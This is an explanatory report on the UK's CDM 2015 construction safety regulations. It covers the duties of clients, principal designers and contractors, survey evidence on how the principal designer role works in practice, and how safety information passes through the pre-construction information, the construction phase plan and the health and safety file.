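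Firms can pay an outside assessor to vet their organisational capability, but the law does not require it. HSE's *Are you a principal designer?* (2026) also accepts self-assessment using the questions in the Common Assessment Standard, published by the industry body Build UK. For individuals, it suggests training records and membership of professional institutions as evidence. HSE's main guidance gives weight to such membership but tells clients to question the individuals, because they need the right experience for the job and must keep their knowledge up to date.

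Regulation 8 also contains three duties that help the firms work together after the client has appointed them:

- Everyone with a duty under the regulations must cooperate with others on the project, and with people on an adjoining site, as far as necessary for all of them to meet their duties.
- Anyone working under another person's control must report to that person anything likely to endanger themselves or others.
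- Anyone who has to provide safety information or instructions must make them comprehensible and provide them as soon as is practicable. HSE suggests simple English, other languages where appropriate, and pictures.

### When the client is a householder

According to *CDM 20 20 vision* (2021), a fundamental reason for the 2015 revision was that the European directive required Britain to cover householders in the regulations. A householder, or "domestic client", is someone who has work done on their own home or a family member's home, unless the work is connected with a business, so a landlord who repairs a rented flat is a commercial client.

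Regulation 7 passes nearly all of a householder's duties to the sole contractor or, if there are several, to the principal contractor. The householder and the principal designer can instead agree in writing that the principal designer will take them on. If a householder appoints nobody, the designer in control of the phase before construction automatically becomes the principal designer, and the contractor in control of construction becomes the principal contractor, in place of the default rule.

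HSE says that a sole contractor should in practice have to do little more than it already does. Transferring the client's duties to the contractor is sensible, since homeowners could hardly be expected to study the regulations before replacing a kitchen. But it removes one of the checks, because the contractor must in effect verify their own competence instead of the client doing so. The contractor also becomes responsible for allowing enough time and money, although the householder still controls the budget. A builder whose customer will not pay for scaffolding has to persuade the customer, absorb the cost or turn down the job.

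### Whether a client can contract out

In *CDM 2015 review*, an article for the magazine Construction Management, the solicitor Evans calls the client's legal responsibility "non-delegable". Advisers and contractors can help a client meet its duties, but the client must still choose them well and oversee their work.

*The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* supports this for commercial clients. They can transfer most of their duties, but only to another client on the same project and by the written agreement described above. The regulations contain no similar provision for transferring duties to consultants or contractors. Suppose the warehouse's client signs a contract in which a project manager "assumes all client duties". The project manager may owe the client money if it does the job badly, but HSE is not a party to the contract and can still hold the client responsible.

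However, a client can delegate much of the work. The law firm Blake Morgan's *CDM 2015 update for the public sector* advises clients to delegate as much as possible to the principal designer, but warns that they cannot eliminate their own risk. That advice is compatible with the regulations if the client picks someone competent and keeps checking. Regulation 4 mostly requires a client to make arrangements and see that they work, and hiring good people is a large part of that. But some decisions stay with the client whatever the contract says. For example, if the principal designer reports that the timetable is too short, a later opening date still needs the client's agreement.

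### What clients understand

HSE's 2026 review left the regulations unchanged but found that clients' understanding of their duties varied. As Gooding summarises it, many clients still believe they can delegate their health and safety responsibilities completely, and the advisers they hire sometimes make the misunderstanding worse. An adviser who offers to "take care of CDM" may lead a client to think it has nothing left to do. Evans likewise describes the belief that a client can outsource its responsibility by contract as a recurring problem.

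Neither gives a figure for how many clients believe this. The Chartered Institute of Building, a professional body for construction managers, launched a survey in 2026 partly to fill such gaps. British Safety Council's *Constant source of frustration* quotes the institute as saying that the industry needed "some quantitative data" on how people interpret and apply the regulations.

After a licensed contractor has removed asbestos, an analyst must inspect the area and test the air before anyone can use it again. This task falls under the separate *Control of Asbestos Regulations 2012*. If the removal contractor appoints the analyst, the analyst has a reason to please the firm whose work they are checking, and that firm will usually want a quick pass so it can finish the job. In informal discussions before HSE opened a formal consultation in November 2025, stakeholders said that independent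 appointment would help protect analysts from bullying and harassment.

For almost 20 years, HSE's guidance had been that clients should appoint the analyst themselves. Yet clients did so in only 46% of cases and removal contractors in 53%, according to Clyde & Co's *HSE consultation ‘Legislative and guidance proposals for the Control of Asbestos Regulations 2012’ revisited* (2026). These figures do not measure compliance with CDM 2015, and some clients may have known about the guidance and ignored it. But the figures suggest that official advice was not enough to make most clients do a task their contractor was willing to do for them.

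HSE decided to change the law so that the removal contractor may no longer appoint the analyst (*Legislative and guidance proposals for the Control of Asbestos Regulations 2012*, 2025, updated with the results in November 2026). HSE set the change to take effect on 24 November 2026 and will enforce it from November 2027. The new rule is easier to enforce than general advice to clients, because an inspector only has to ask who appointed the analyst.

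The law cannot guarantee that clients will choose a good analyst, and some stakeholders questioned in informal discussions whether clients were competent to do so. HSE is preparing simpler guidance to help them. It also considered making accreditation compulsory for organisations that survey buildings for asbestos, but decided to keep recommending that clients use accredited ones.

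## The principal designer and coordination before work starts

Designers can each make sensible choices that are dangerous in combination. Suppose the architect of the warehouse moves the ventilation plant from the roof to the ground beside the east wall, so that technicians don't have to climb to it. The structural engineer chooses long roof beams that a crane can lift in one piece, so that the steel erectors have fewer joints to bolt together at height. But the crane needs to stand beside the east wall too. If a contractor builds the plant's foundations there first, the crane won't fit, and the erectors may have to join shorter beams ten metres up.

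Both designers have tried to do what regulation 9 requires, and neither would find the problem by checking their own drawings. They have a duty to cooperate, but someone has to notice that they need to. Under CDM 2015, this is the principal designer's job on any project likely to involve more than one contractor.

### What regulation 11 requires

Under regulation 11(1) of *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015*, the principal designer must plan, manage and monitor the pre-construction phase and coordinate health and safety during it. The aim is a project without risks to anyone's health or safety, so far as is reasonably practicable.

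Regulation 11(2) requires the principal designer to take the general principles of prevention into account, particularly when the team decides which jobs will overlap, which will follow one another and how long each will take. The conflict over the crane is partly about sequence. The contractor could put up the steel first and pour the plant's foundations afterwards, if the timetable allows.

Regulation 11(3) requires the principal designer to identify foreseeable risks and to eliminate or control them, so far as is reasonably practicable. It protects the same three groups as regulation 9 but applies across all the designs. A principal designer who only collects the other designers' risk assessments has not complied. If a detail is unsafe, both its designer and the principal designer could be in breach over the same risk. Regulation 11(3) avoids the drafting gap in regulation 9 because it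 puts elimination and control into a single duty.

The principal designer must "ensure" that all designers comply with regulation 9 and that everyone involved in the pre-construction phase cooperates. This is stronger than the client's duty to take "reasonable steps" to see that the principal designer complies. However, the principal designer's two duties describe how to fulfil the general duty in regulation 11(1), which is limited to what is reasonably practicable, so a principal designer could argue that the same limit applies to them.

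A principal designer usually cannot dismiss an engineer whom the client has hired, so much of this work depends on persuasion. *The design coordination role at the pre-construction stage of construction projects* (Ndekugri, Ankrah and Adaku, 2021) found that principal designers remind designers of their duties, review their drawings and hold design review meetings. Some first meet each discipline separately, because designers can be uncomfortable having their work challenged in front of other designers.

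Regulation 11(6) requires the principal designer to help the client provide the pre-construction information, and to pass on whatever is within the principal designer's control, promptly and in a convenient form. The recipients include firms that the client is only considering, so a contractor bidding to demolish an old shed on the warehouse site should hear about the asbestos in its roof before naming a price.

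Regulation 11(7) requires the principal designer, throughout their appointment, to liaise with the principal contractor and share information that the contractor needs to plan and manage construction.

The regulations define the pre-construction phase as any period in which design or preparatory work takes place, and allow it to continue during construction. If the steel supplier alters a connection between two beams in the fourth month of building, that is design work and someone still has to coordinate it.

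Ndekugri, Ankrah and Adaku write in *Performance Barriers for Coordination of Health and Safety during the Preconstruction Phase* (2023) that some clients end the principal designer's appointment when building starts. The regulations may have encouraged this by letting the principal contractor take over the health and safety file if the principal designer leaves early. The paper argues that this provision suits projects that are fully designed before work starts, and that the principal designer should normally stay until the project ends.

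### Control over the pre-construction phase

The client must appoint a designer "with control over the pre-construction phase". This requirement has two tests. The first is whether the person or firm meets the broad definition of a designer in CDM 2015. *Principal designer role*, guidance from the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), says that the principal designer does not have to do any design work on the project. An engineering practice that has done no design work for the warehouse could therefore take the role.

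The second test is control, which the regulations do not define. *HSE's Research Paper on the Principal Designer Role within CDM 2015* (Desbordes and Moore, 2023), an article for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, reports that people in the industry wanted more clarity about whether a principal designer controls the whole phase or only coordinates the designers on safety, and whether the job is to manage the phase or also to lead it.

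On a practical reading, a principal designer has control if they can call the designers together, see drawings while they can still be changed, and either get a dangerous design changed or take the disagreement to the client. Most of this control comes from the client, through the contracts it signs and the access it allows, so a client can appoint a firm as principal designer without giving it control. An engineer at one large design consultancy told Ndekugri and colleagues, "if we're not in control, we're not going to get appointed". The consultancy avoids the problem by refusing the role on other firms' designs.

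It is hardest to tell who has control on design-and-build projects, where one contractor finishes the design and constructs the building. The client's architect may draw an outline and then leave or start working for the contractor, who often changes the design to save money. An architect who stayed on as principal designer would be responsible for the safety of changes that the contractor wanted and was paying for.

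### Three attempts at one role

The European directive required a safety coordinator for the preparation of a project but did not specify what kind of professional should do the job. The British regulations have given the role three names and two positions in the project.

The 1994 regulations created the planning supervisor, who had to see that designers gave adequate regard to safety and cooperated with one another. The planning supervisor did not have to be a designer. The 2007 regulations replaced this role with the CDM coordinator, whose main job was to advise the client.

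The studies of these earlier regimes that Ndekugri and colleagues reviewed found very little real coordination before construction. Firms reused documents from previous projects without adapting them, and produced much of their paperwork to protect themselves from legal liability.

According to Desbordes and Moore's summary, an independent evaluation in 2012 found that clients often appointed the CDM coordinator too late and provided too little money and time, and that many coordinators were poorly integrated into the project team. These faults reinforce one another. If a coordinator arrives after the architect has fixed the roof height and the engineer has sized the steel, acting on any objection means paying people to redo their work. The client may then conclude that coordinators cause delay and appoint the next one even later.

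CDM 2015 therefore moved the coordination role into the design team. Its explanatory note describes the principal designer as more central to the project than the CDM coordinator, because the principal designer must be a designer with control over the pre-construction phase. In *The Principal Designer role*, a 2017 conference talk on behalf of HSE, Bull said the role should mirror the principal contractor's, with one dutyholder coordinating safety in the design and the other coordinating it on site.

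Some people in the industry suspected that the CDM coordinator role was also removed to cut costs. Designing Buildings' *What now for CDM 2015?* said this appeared to be the aim, and pointed out that the questions in HSE's review showed that HSE expected savings. The article added that proper coordination costs money whoever does it.

Practice changed more slowly than the law. Ndekugri and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Knutt in which over 70% of practitioners were still working to the 2007 rules. Reeve, quoted in Construction Management about an early survey, estimated that only about a quarter of firms were behaving as the new regulations intended, and said the rest were still "pulling in consultants from the safety arena". Four years later, *CDM 20 20 vision* reported that clients were increasingly appointing the principal designer in good time, but still commonly chose someone who was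 not actively involved in the design.

### What principal designers do

HSE commissioned three consultants, Webster, Roles and Perry, to carry out a rapid independent review of the role, and published it in June 2023 as research report RR1198, *Implementation of the Principal Designer Role within CDM 2015*. The consultants drew on 849 responses to an online survey and on information from 20 organisations with an interest in the role.

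The survey listed 20 activities that a principal designer might carry out. Respondents said that the principal designer performed 13 of them on average, and all 20 on 14% of projects. The list was indicative, and a simple project may not need every activity, so 13 out of 20 does not mean 65% compliance. But HSE, in its summary of the research, describes compliance with the functions in the regulations as variable.

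The detailed figures, which Desbordes and Moore report, show which parts of the job principal designers were most likely to do:

| What respondents said the principal designer did | Share |
|---|---|
| Liaised with the principal contractor | 89% |
| Collated the pre-construction information | 88% |
| Had a process for deciding what belonged in the health and safety file | 78% |
| Worked with designers to reduce risks | 69% |
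| Held design review meetings | 66% |
| Obtained the details of temporary works designers | 50% |
| Obtained further information that temporary works designers needed | 39% |
| Worked with temporary works designers to reduce risks | 38% |

The principal designers handled information more consistently than they dealt with the designs themselves. About a third of respondents did not agree that the principal designer had held design review meetings, which are the obvious place to find conflicts between designs, such as the plant and the crane needing the same piece of ground.

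Contact with the designers of temporary works was weaker still. Ndekugri and colleagues describe temporary works, such as the props that hold up a column until its bracing is in place, as one of the riskiest aspects of construction. The contractor often arranges their design after the permanent design is largely complete, when the principal designer may have left. Ndekugri and colleagues argue that the principal designer's duty covers temporary works as well as permanent ones, because the choice of a permanent structure determines what must support it during construction.

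DIOHAS's *Proportionate and Practicable CDM for Designers* says that principal designers should not get involved in the daily design and management of temporary works on site, but should understand the brief for those works, including their purpose, dimensions, loads and ground conditions. For the warehouse, the principal designer would ask early what will hold the frame up while it is incomplete, and leave the contractor to check the props each morning.

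#### When clients make the appointment, and whom they choose

Respondents said that clients had appointed 62% of principal designers by the concept stage, when the main ideas for a building take shape, and another 27% later, after the team had made many of the important design decisions.

The people working as principal designers came from several professions. They most often belonged to the Institution of Civil Engineers (19%), the Royal Institute of British Architects (18%) or the Chartered Institute of Building (17%). Most of the firms were small, and the most common types were self-employed people and firms with fewer than ten staff. More of the organisations had a health and safety role than a design role, nearly six years after a change in the law that was meant to move the job into the design team.

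Just over half of respondents rated the potential value of the principal designer role to future projects as high, and another 21% rated it as moderate to high. These ratings were of potential value, so they do not show that current appointments were worth their fees.

#### How far to trust the survey

The 849 respondents were volunteers, so the 62% figure does not have the margin of error of about three percentage points either way that a random sample of that size would give. BDC Magazine's *New construction industry research to broaden understanding* (2021) published HSE's open invitation to anyone who had been a principal designer, held another role under CDM 2015 or worked on a project that had a principal designer. The survey took about half an hour and closed on 5 March 2021, two weeks after the same invitation appeared in Specification Online's *New research into role of Principal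 Designer* (2021).

People who volunteered for a half-hour survey about the principal designer probably knew and cared more about the role than the average builder or client, and some were describing their own work. Both would tend to make the results look better than normal practice, although people with a grievance may have volunteered too. Because HSE asked for experience of the role, we can learn little from the survey about projects whose clients had never appointed anyone. The survey is most useful for comparing one activity with another, since it is hard to see why volunteers would exaggerate their contact with contractors but not with temporary works designers.

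### What gets in the way

The two papers by Ndekugri and colleagues help explain these patterns. Both draw on the same 14 focus groups, which met online in July and early August 2020 and had 89 participants. The researchers recruited people with relevant experience through professional bodies and online networks, transcribed the discussions and sorted their comments into themes. The 2021 paper covers who does the job and how, and the 2023 paper covers the obstacles.

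Focus groups are good for finding out how a problem arises, but they cannot show how common it is. The papers report how often participants mentioned something, and one talkative person can raise that count. The participants were also unrepresentative, since 58 of the 89 were health and safety practitioners and only one was an architect. HSE staff, including inspectors, took an active part in every group, which may have made some people less willing to admit to breaking the law.

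The participants thought that CDM 2015 had brought some progress. Clients now nearly always appointed a principal designer, and they made the appointment earlier than they had under the 2007 rules. Arrangements for the role varied widely. Participants most often mentioned a principal contractor that also acted as principal designer, with help from designers and safety advisers (14 mentions). They mentioned clients who kept the role in-house 13 times, mostly large organisations with their own engineers, and lead designers in the role 12 times, usually with a safety adviser's support.

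Principal designers also did work that the regulations do not assign to them. They submitted the client's notification to HSE, reviewed the contractor's construction phase plan and helped to check whether other firms were competent. They also spent significant time educating clients about their duties, which Ndekugri and colleagues regard as a leftover from the CDM coordinator's advisory role. This work is useful, but it means that less of an already small fee is left for reviewing designs.

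The obstacles often began with the client. Some clients appointed a principal designer only as a formality, or picked only the services they were willing to pay for. One principal designer reported losing jobs with smaller clients immediately after explaining the cost. On other projects, the client's project manager controlled the appointment and kept the principal designer away from the client, the only person who could settle a dispute with another designer.

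Some principal designers also did the job badly. One participant said, "I don't often see PDs challenging designs", and described people who assembled the documents and attended a meeting before work started. Ndekugri and colleagues attribute this passivity partly to an imbalance of power. A principal designer who knows less about structures than the structural engineer will struggle to question the engineer's calculations. Even one with the right expertise may give way if the project manager or lead designer appears to speak for the client. The problem is worst when the main contractor holds the role and subcontracts it to a consultant, who then has to resist cost-cutting by the firm paying the fee.

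Insurance discouraged other capable firms. Some design consultants said their insurers would not cover them as principal designers, and Ndekugri and colleagues point to a 2021 case to explain why insurers might be nervous. A consultant had charged £3,978 to check the design of a slipform rig, a moving mould for casting concrete. The rig proved defective, and the main contractor, Multiplex, replaced it at considerable cost. The subcontractor was insolvent and the rig's designer had no insurance, so Multiplex pursued the consultant's insurer. The court decided that the consultant had owed Multiplex no duty of care, but the claim showed that a firm paid a tiny fee can be pursued for a very large loss.

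### Late, cheap and nominal appointments in 2026

Gooding reports in *CDM a decade on* that the principal designer role was the most significant area of concern in HSE's 2026 review of CDM 2015. In many cases, clients appointed the principal designer late, often just before construction began. By then the principal designer can record the risks in a design but has little chance of removing them. Reviewers also heard about cheap services from people with only brief training, and about continuing uncertainty over how competent a principal designer must be and what the job includes. Some people had come to see the appointment mainly as a compliance exercise. A separate role under building regulations, with a nearly identical title, has added to the confusion.

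Gooding gives no figures for late appointments, so his account is compatible with the 62% in RR1198. If a quarter or more of appointments come after the concept stage, people will see many late ones. But late appointment was also one of the main criticisms of the CDM coordinator in 2012. Changing who may hold the role has not been enough to change when clients think about it. A principal designer appointed the week before building starts has no more influence than a coordinator would have had.

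HSE nevertheless kept the regulations as they were. Construction Management's *CDM 2015 'remains fit for purpose', concludes HSE review* quotes HSE as accepting that "gaps remain" in compliance, but HSE did not think these gaps justified changing the law. It also concluded that the dutyholder roles had helped coordination. Gooding says the priorities that follow from the review include appointing competent principal designers earlier and providing clearer guidance on the role.

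### An independent coordinator or one with design authority

Critics of the 2015 change argue that safety needs someone with no stake in the design. An architect who is also the principal designer has to judge their own work, and may be reluctant to revise a drawing the client already likes. One designer told Ndekugri and colleagues that firms combining the role with other services often do it less well. Their paper suggests that clients prioritise cost and appearance at the expense of safety. According to Designing Buildings, clients and developers had valued the independence of the earlier coordinators.

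In the Engineering Council's *Annex I Extract from CDM Role of PD* (2019), a working group of engineers argued for a specialist principal designer who is independent of every designer and contractor and can advise all of them throughout the project. The group considered this particularly valuable on design-and-build projects, where the design team may end up working for the contractor. If the client appoints the principal designer directly, the contractor cannot pressure them by threatening their fee.

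The main argument against an outside specialist is that Britain had relied on outside advisers for 20 years, with disappointing results. An outsider may see drawings only when they are nearly finished and may lack the knowledge to propose a better design. A lead designer hears about a change to the architect's plan for the ventilation plant on the day it happens, and can ask the structural engineer about the crane that afternoon.

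Neither RR1198 nor the focus groups compared accidents under the two arrangements, so they can't settle the dispute. Boyle compared the principal designer with the PSDP, the equivalent role in Ireland. The PSDP seemed to have the more distinct identity, but Boyle interviewed only five professionals and concluded that effectiveness depends more on implementation than on formal duties.

A contributor to SHP proposed a compromise in which the coordinator belongs to the project team but is independent of the design work under review. CDM 2015 already allows this, since a principal designer must be a designer with control but need not design anything on the project. The client for the warehouse could appoint a second engineering practice at the concept stage and write into every designer's contract that no drawing goes to a contractor until that practice has reviewed it. Paying another firm may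 be worthwhile for a large or complicated building, but on a small job the client will probably ask the architect to be principal designer.

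## How contractors take over the remaining risks and the information they receive

Even a well-coordinated design leaves some risks for the people on site. Suppose the warehouse has an upstairs office with a concrete floor on long steel beams. The engineer has chosen slender beams that rely on the hardened concrete to stop them twisting sideways. While the concrete cures, the beams carry its full weight with only temporary bracing to hold them steady. Decades later, a demolition crew that breaks up the floor first will make the beams unstable again, perhaps while an excavator is standing on them.

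Heavier beams would have avoided the instability, but assume that their cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk, so regulation 9 allowed the slender ones. The instability is then a residual risk, one that remains after the designer has done what is reasonably practicable. Nisbet and Zhang (2026), in *Operationalising Health and Safety Regulations Through Design Science Research*, explain that designers should hand such risks to whoever controls the next stage, typically the principal contractor. The engineer must supply information about the beams, and contractors must keep the bracing in place and warn the people working around it.

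### Running the site

Regulation 13 requires the principal contractor to plan, manage and monitor the construction phase, and to coordinate health and safety throughout, so that the work is done without risks to health or safety, so far as is reasonably practicable. The principal contractor must consider the general principles of prevention when deciding which jobs will overlap and how long each will take. For example, it could keep electricians out of the space under the beams while another crew pours the concrete.

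The principal contractor must also organise cooperation between contractors, including those who work on the site one after another. For example, the steel erectors may have left before the concrete crew arrives, so someone has to explain to the crew what the bracing is for. HSE suggests regular planning meetings, but does not expect the principal contractor to supervise every contractor's work in detail.

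Everyone who works on the site must have a suitable induction. HSE says it should cover the site's particular risks, and that an architect who visits occasionally needs one too. The principal contractor must keep unauthorised people out, which takes more thought if a public footpath crosses the site or there is a school next door. It must also provide toilets and other welfare facilities throughout the construction phase.

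CDM 2015 changed the principal contractor's role less than the others. Wustemann writes that the duties stayed largely the same, except that the principal contractor took over some of the communication work of the abolished CDM coordinator.

### Each contractor's own work

Under regulation 15, every contractor must plan, manage and monitor its own work. Like a designer, a contractor must not start work until it is satisfied that the client knows the client's own duties. If there is more than one contractor, each must follow the relevant parts of the construction phase plan and any directions from the principal contractor or principal designer. The principal designer can therefore direct contractors, a power the regulations do not expressly give it over other designers.

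A contractor must not put anyone to work on a site unless that person has the necessary skills, knowledge, training and experience, or is obtaining them. HSE warns against relying only on a certification card, and says that someone who occasionally deputises for a colleague may need refresher training more often than the person who does the job every day. For example, the deputy foreman in charge on the day of the pour may never have worked with braced beams.

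Contractors must give their workers appropriate supervision, instructions and information. The information must cover risks created by another contractor if the workers' own contractor ought reasonably to know about them. The concrete contractor must therefore tell its crew about the beams, even though a different firm put them up. Workers must also know what to do in serious and imminent danger. HSE says they should stop work immediately, report the danger and go to a safe place.

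### The detailed rules in Part 4

Part 4 of *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* sets standards for physical conditions on a site, including excavations, explosives, vehicles, fire, fresh air and lighting. A contractor must comply with the rules that affect it or its workers, or that concern matters within its control. Householders have few other duties under CDM 2015, but they must also comply with these rules if they control how a builder does the work.

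The rules vary in strictness:

| Wording | Example | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|---|
| No qualification | Nobody may load a structure so heavily that it becomes unsafe | Achieve the result, whatever the cost |
| "All practicable steps" | Preventing the collapse of a structure that building work has temporarily weakened | Whatever is feasible, even at a high cost |
| "Suitable and sufficient steps" | Preventing a vehicle from falling into an excavation | Enough to deal with the particular danger |
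| "So far as is reasonably practicable" | Keeping the site in good order | Whatever would not be grossly disproportionate to the risk |

Cost and effort are no defence to breaching an absolute duty. A contractor that leaves timber with dangerous projecting nails on site has broken the law, even if it had a good system for clearing up. With a qualified duty, the contractor can try to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Both kinds of duty can apply to the same facilities. For example, the principal contractor must ensure that the site has toilets, while each contractor must provide them for its own workers so far as is reasonably practicable.

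The beams come under regulation 19, which requires "all practicable steps" to prevent a collapse where there would otherwise be danger. Lawyers generally read "practicable" as stricter than "reasonably practicable", so that expense is not an excuse. The engineer could weigh the cost of heavier beams against the risk, but the contractor cannot leave out the bracing on those grounds. The bracing must also withstand any foreseeable load.

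For some work, Part 4 also sets a timetable for inspections. A competent person must inspect a supported excavation at the start of each shift and after any event likely to have weakened it. If the inspector is not satisfied, they must tell the person who requested the inspection before the shift ends and provide a written report within 24 hours. Work in the excavation must stop until the problem is fixed. Part 4 has no similar timetable for bracing on a beam, so the contractors must set their own.

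Official and industry guidance use different words for these levels of duty. HSE's glossary reserves "must" for absolute duties and "should" for qualified ones, although HSE guidance sometimes uses "must, as far as reasonably practicable". CECA's *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* (2016), a guide from the trade body for civil engineering contractors, uses "must" for everything the law requires and "should" for good practice beyond it. A site manager used to CECA's guide could mistake HSE's "should" for optional advice when it describes a legal duty.

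### Three documents

CDM 2015 relies on three documents to carry information through a project. The table combines the requirements of the regulations with HSE's guidance.

| | Pre-construction information | Construction phase plan | Health and safety file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces it | The client, with the principal designer's help | The principal contractor, or the contractor if there is only one | The principal designer, with information from designers and the principal contractor |
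| Who receives it | Every designer and contractor that the client has appointed or is considering | The contractors, who must follow the parts relevant to their work | The client, who must make it available to anyone who needs it to comply with the law |
| What it must contain | Relevant facts about the project, its management and its hazards, and anything useful in an existing file | Safety arrangements, site rules and specific measures for particularly risky work | Information that people are likely to need to do later work safely |
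| If the principal designer leaves early | The client remains responsible for it | The principal contractor continues to update it | The principal contractor takes it over and completes it |
| If the owner sells the building | No rule on handing it over | No rule on handing it over | The seller must give it to the buyer and explain what it is for |

#### Pre-construction information

The client must supply pre-construction information as soon as is practicable. HSE says that bidders need enough of it, early enough, to understand the work they are pricing. The client should also take reasonable steps to fill gaps in the records it already holds. If an old drawing does not show what is under the floor, for example, the client might pay for a survey. HSE expects the information to grow as the design develops, and says that a preliminary bundle is unlikely to be enough.

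If the principal designer leaves before the end of the project, HSE expects them to hand over the unfinished file and also to brief the principal contractor on the risks that remain in the design and how the designers have tried to control them.

#### The construction phase plan

The principal contractor must have a plan drawn up before setting up the site, and must keep the plan up to date. Schedule 3 to *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations* lists work that needs specific measures in the plan, such as tunnelling, diving and assembling or dismantling heavy prefabricated components. HSE wants the plan to be as simple as possible, and tells contractors to leave out generic risk assessments, detailed safety method statements and records of how they reached their decisions.

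The regulations do not specifically require a principal contractor that leaves during construction to hand the plan to its replacement. The general duty to cooperate may require the handover, but a careful client would make it a term of the contract.

#### The health and safety file

The health and safety file is for people who will maintain, alter or demolish the structure. HSE suggests including remaining hazards, safe loads for floors and roofs, hazardous materials, the location of buried services, and drawings of the building as built. It tells dutyholders to leave out the pre-construction information and the construction phase plan, because they will not help anyone plan future work.

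The client should normally keep the file for the life of the building. An owner who sells part of the building must pass on the relevant information, and one who leases it out should make the file available to the tenant.

Some buildings have no file, because HSE says that only projects with more than one contractor need one. On a literal reading, the duties that pass from a householder to the builder include giving the file to anyone who buys the home. A homeowner who sells ten years later may therefore have no duty under CDM 2015 to pass the file on, and the builder, who would have that duty, probably no longer has the file.

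### Following the warning about the beams

On the drawings, the engineer tells the builders to keep the bracing in place until the engineer confirms that the concrete is strong enough, and tells any future demolition crew to support the beams before breaking up the floor. The engineer also tells the principal designer about the risk.

HSE says that a warning like this should go into the pre-construction information, so that firms bidding for the work can allow for the bracing. But the engineer may not pass it on if they think the danger is obvious. The engineer may also settle on slender beams after the client has sent the information to bidders. Unless somebody sends the bidders an update, the winning firm may have priced the job without bracing.

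The principal contractor then has to act on the warning by setting out in the construction phase plan who checks the bracing, who can authorise its removal and how to stop people stacking materials on the new floor. A plan copied from another project will probably contain none of this. Even a good plan will fail if the foreman never explains it to the crew, or if a ventilation fitter finds a brace in the way and takes it out.

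The instruction about demolition belongs in the health and safety file. HSE lists bracing among the structural principles to consider for the file. HSE's *How the CDM Regulations are applied and administered in the entertainment industry* gives the similar example of a novel structure that workers must dismantle in a particular order to keep it stable.

The warning is easiest to lose at this stage. If the project team recorded it only in the construction phase plan, it will be lost when construction ends, because the plan does not go into the health and safety file. The principal designer has to rewrite the warning for readers who know nothing about the original project. The principal contractor must supply any relevant information it has, but a subcontractor has no specific duty to contribute to the file. If the steel erectors changed the connections between the beams and told nobody, the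 file will describe the original connections instead of the ones they built.

When a new owner eventually decides to demolish the warehouse, they must include the relevant contents of the file in the pre-construction information. The contractor must plan the work to prevent danger or, if that is not practicable, reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Regulation 20 also requires written arrangements before demolition starts. If the file is missing, the contractor may have to work out from a survey that the floor is holding the beams steady.

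The warning may have to pass from the engineer to the principal designer, then to the client, a buyer, the demolition contractor and finally the crew. If each of these five handovers works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the warning will reach the crew only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). These figures are illustrative, but they show that a warning can be lost even when each handover is fairly reliable. A second copy helps only if it is passed on separately. The engineer's drawings, for example, would give little protection if the only surviving set were in the same lost file.

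### Reporting problems back to the designers

People on site may discover dangers that the designers missed. Under the reporting duty in regulation 8, a steel erector who sees a beam twisting must tell their supervisor. The supervisor also works under someone's control and has the same duty, so the warning should reach the principal contractor. HSE wants whoever is in charge of a job to urge workers to stop and speak up if they notice a danger.

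Regulation 14 requires the principal contractor to set up arrangements for cooperating with workers on safety. The principal contractor must also consult them in good time about matters that may affect their health, safety or welfare, unless their employer has already done so. Workers or their representatives can inspect and copy relevant safety information that the principal contractor holds, so the concrete crew could ask to see the engineer's note. Exceptions include matters of national security, personal information, some commercially damaging material and documents obtained for legal proceedings.

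The principal contractor must share information relevant to managing the pre-construction phase with the principal designer. That phase can continue during building, so the duty covers problems that require a design change. HSE gives the example of contaminated ground, which may affect the choice of foundation piles. If the twisting beam needs stronger bracing, the principal designer can take the problem to the engineer, who must deal with foreseeable risks again when modifying the design.

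This duty lasts only as long as the principal designer's appointment. If the client has ended the appointment early to save money, the principal contractor must still cooperate with the engineer, but no coordinator is responsible for checking how the change affects everyone else's designs. This matters particularly for bracing and other temporary works, because many principal designers already have little contact with them.

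The regulations also do not require anyone to report problems to the original designers after the project ends. If a maintenance worker finds a cracked floor above the beams 15 years later, they must tell whoever controls the maintenance work. The engineer may never hear about it, and may use the same detail in other buildings.

### Generic, oversized and late paperwork

Regulation 8(6) requires information to be comprehensible and provided promptly. CIC, the umbrella body for construction's professional institutions, suggests in *CDM 2015 an inter-institutional report* that this may be the most significant clause in regulation 8. HSE says people should provide only the information needed to prevent harm, because anything else can obscure the important messages.

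Much of the paperwork falls short of this. According to Gooding, contributors to HSE's 2026 review often mentioned generic text copied from other projects, disproportionately large health and safety files, and risk information that had little to do with the job. Documents were often scattered across computer systems. Gooding concludes that the main difficulty is now managing information so that people can use it, rather than producing it.

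Evans, the solicitor who wrote about the same review, likewise says that firms produce documents because others expect them and complete risk registers because the process requires it. Rospower's *CIOB wants to know if CDM is working*, a contractor's opinion piece, distinguishes between a plan that the site team consults and "a 40-page generic template" that stays in the site office.

These accounts agree, but none gives a figure for how many plans or files are poor, and the people who comment on regulations may be the ones with complaints. Still, the problem has continued through at least one rewrite of the law. An evaluation in 2010 had already raised concerns about bureaucracy under the 2007 regulations, and reducing it was one of the aims of CDM 2015.

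Part of the reason may be that a long document feels safer to the firm that writes it. It is easy to prove that a firm left out a warning, but if the warning is deep in a long file, the firm can say that it provided the information. That argument may be getting weaker. Evans says that regulators increasingly look at whether dutyholders controlled the risk, and are less willing to accept procedural compliance as a defence.

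Information can also arrive late. A principal designer whom the client appoints late has little time to collect information for the contractors. The health and safety file can also be late at the end of the project. *The health and safety file*, an Isle of Man Government information sheet that still refers to the planning supervisor of the 1994 regulations, allows the complete file to follow as soon as practical if it is not ready because the builders rushed to meet a deadline. CDM 2015 has no such allowance and requires the handover at the end of the project. By then, the subcontractors who know what they built may have moved to other jobs, and HSE warns that getting information from them after they leave can be difficult.

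### Digital records

One response is to attach warnings to a building information model, a digital model that holds data about each part of a structure. HSE's guidance already suggests using such models to give contractors key information. The engineer could link the warning to the beams, so anyone who selected a beam on a screen would see it. Nisbet and Zhang describe a 2019 proposal by Mzyece and colleagues for managing all three CDM documents with these models and a shared store of project data.

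ISO 19650-6, an international standard published in 2025, covers how to structure, share and maintain health and safety information during a project. It encourages project teams to treat information about risks and precautions as a shared resource, and to use it later to improve how their organisations work. In principle, an engineering firm could then find every project on which it had used the same kind of beam.

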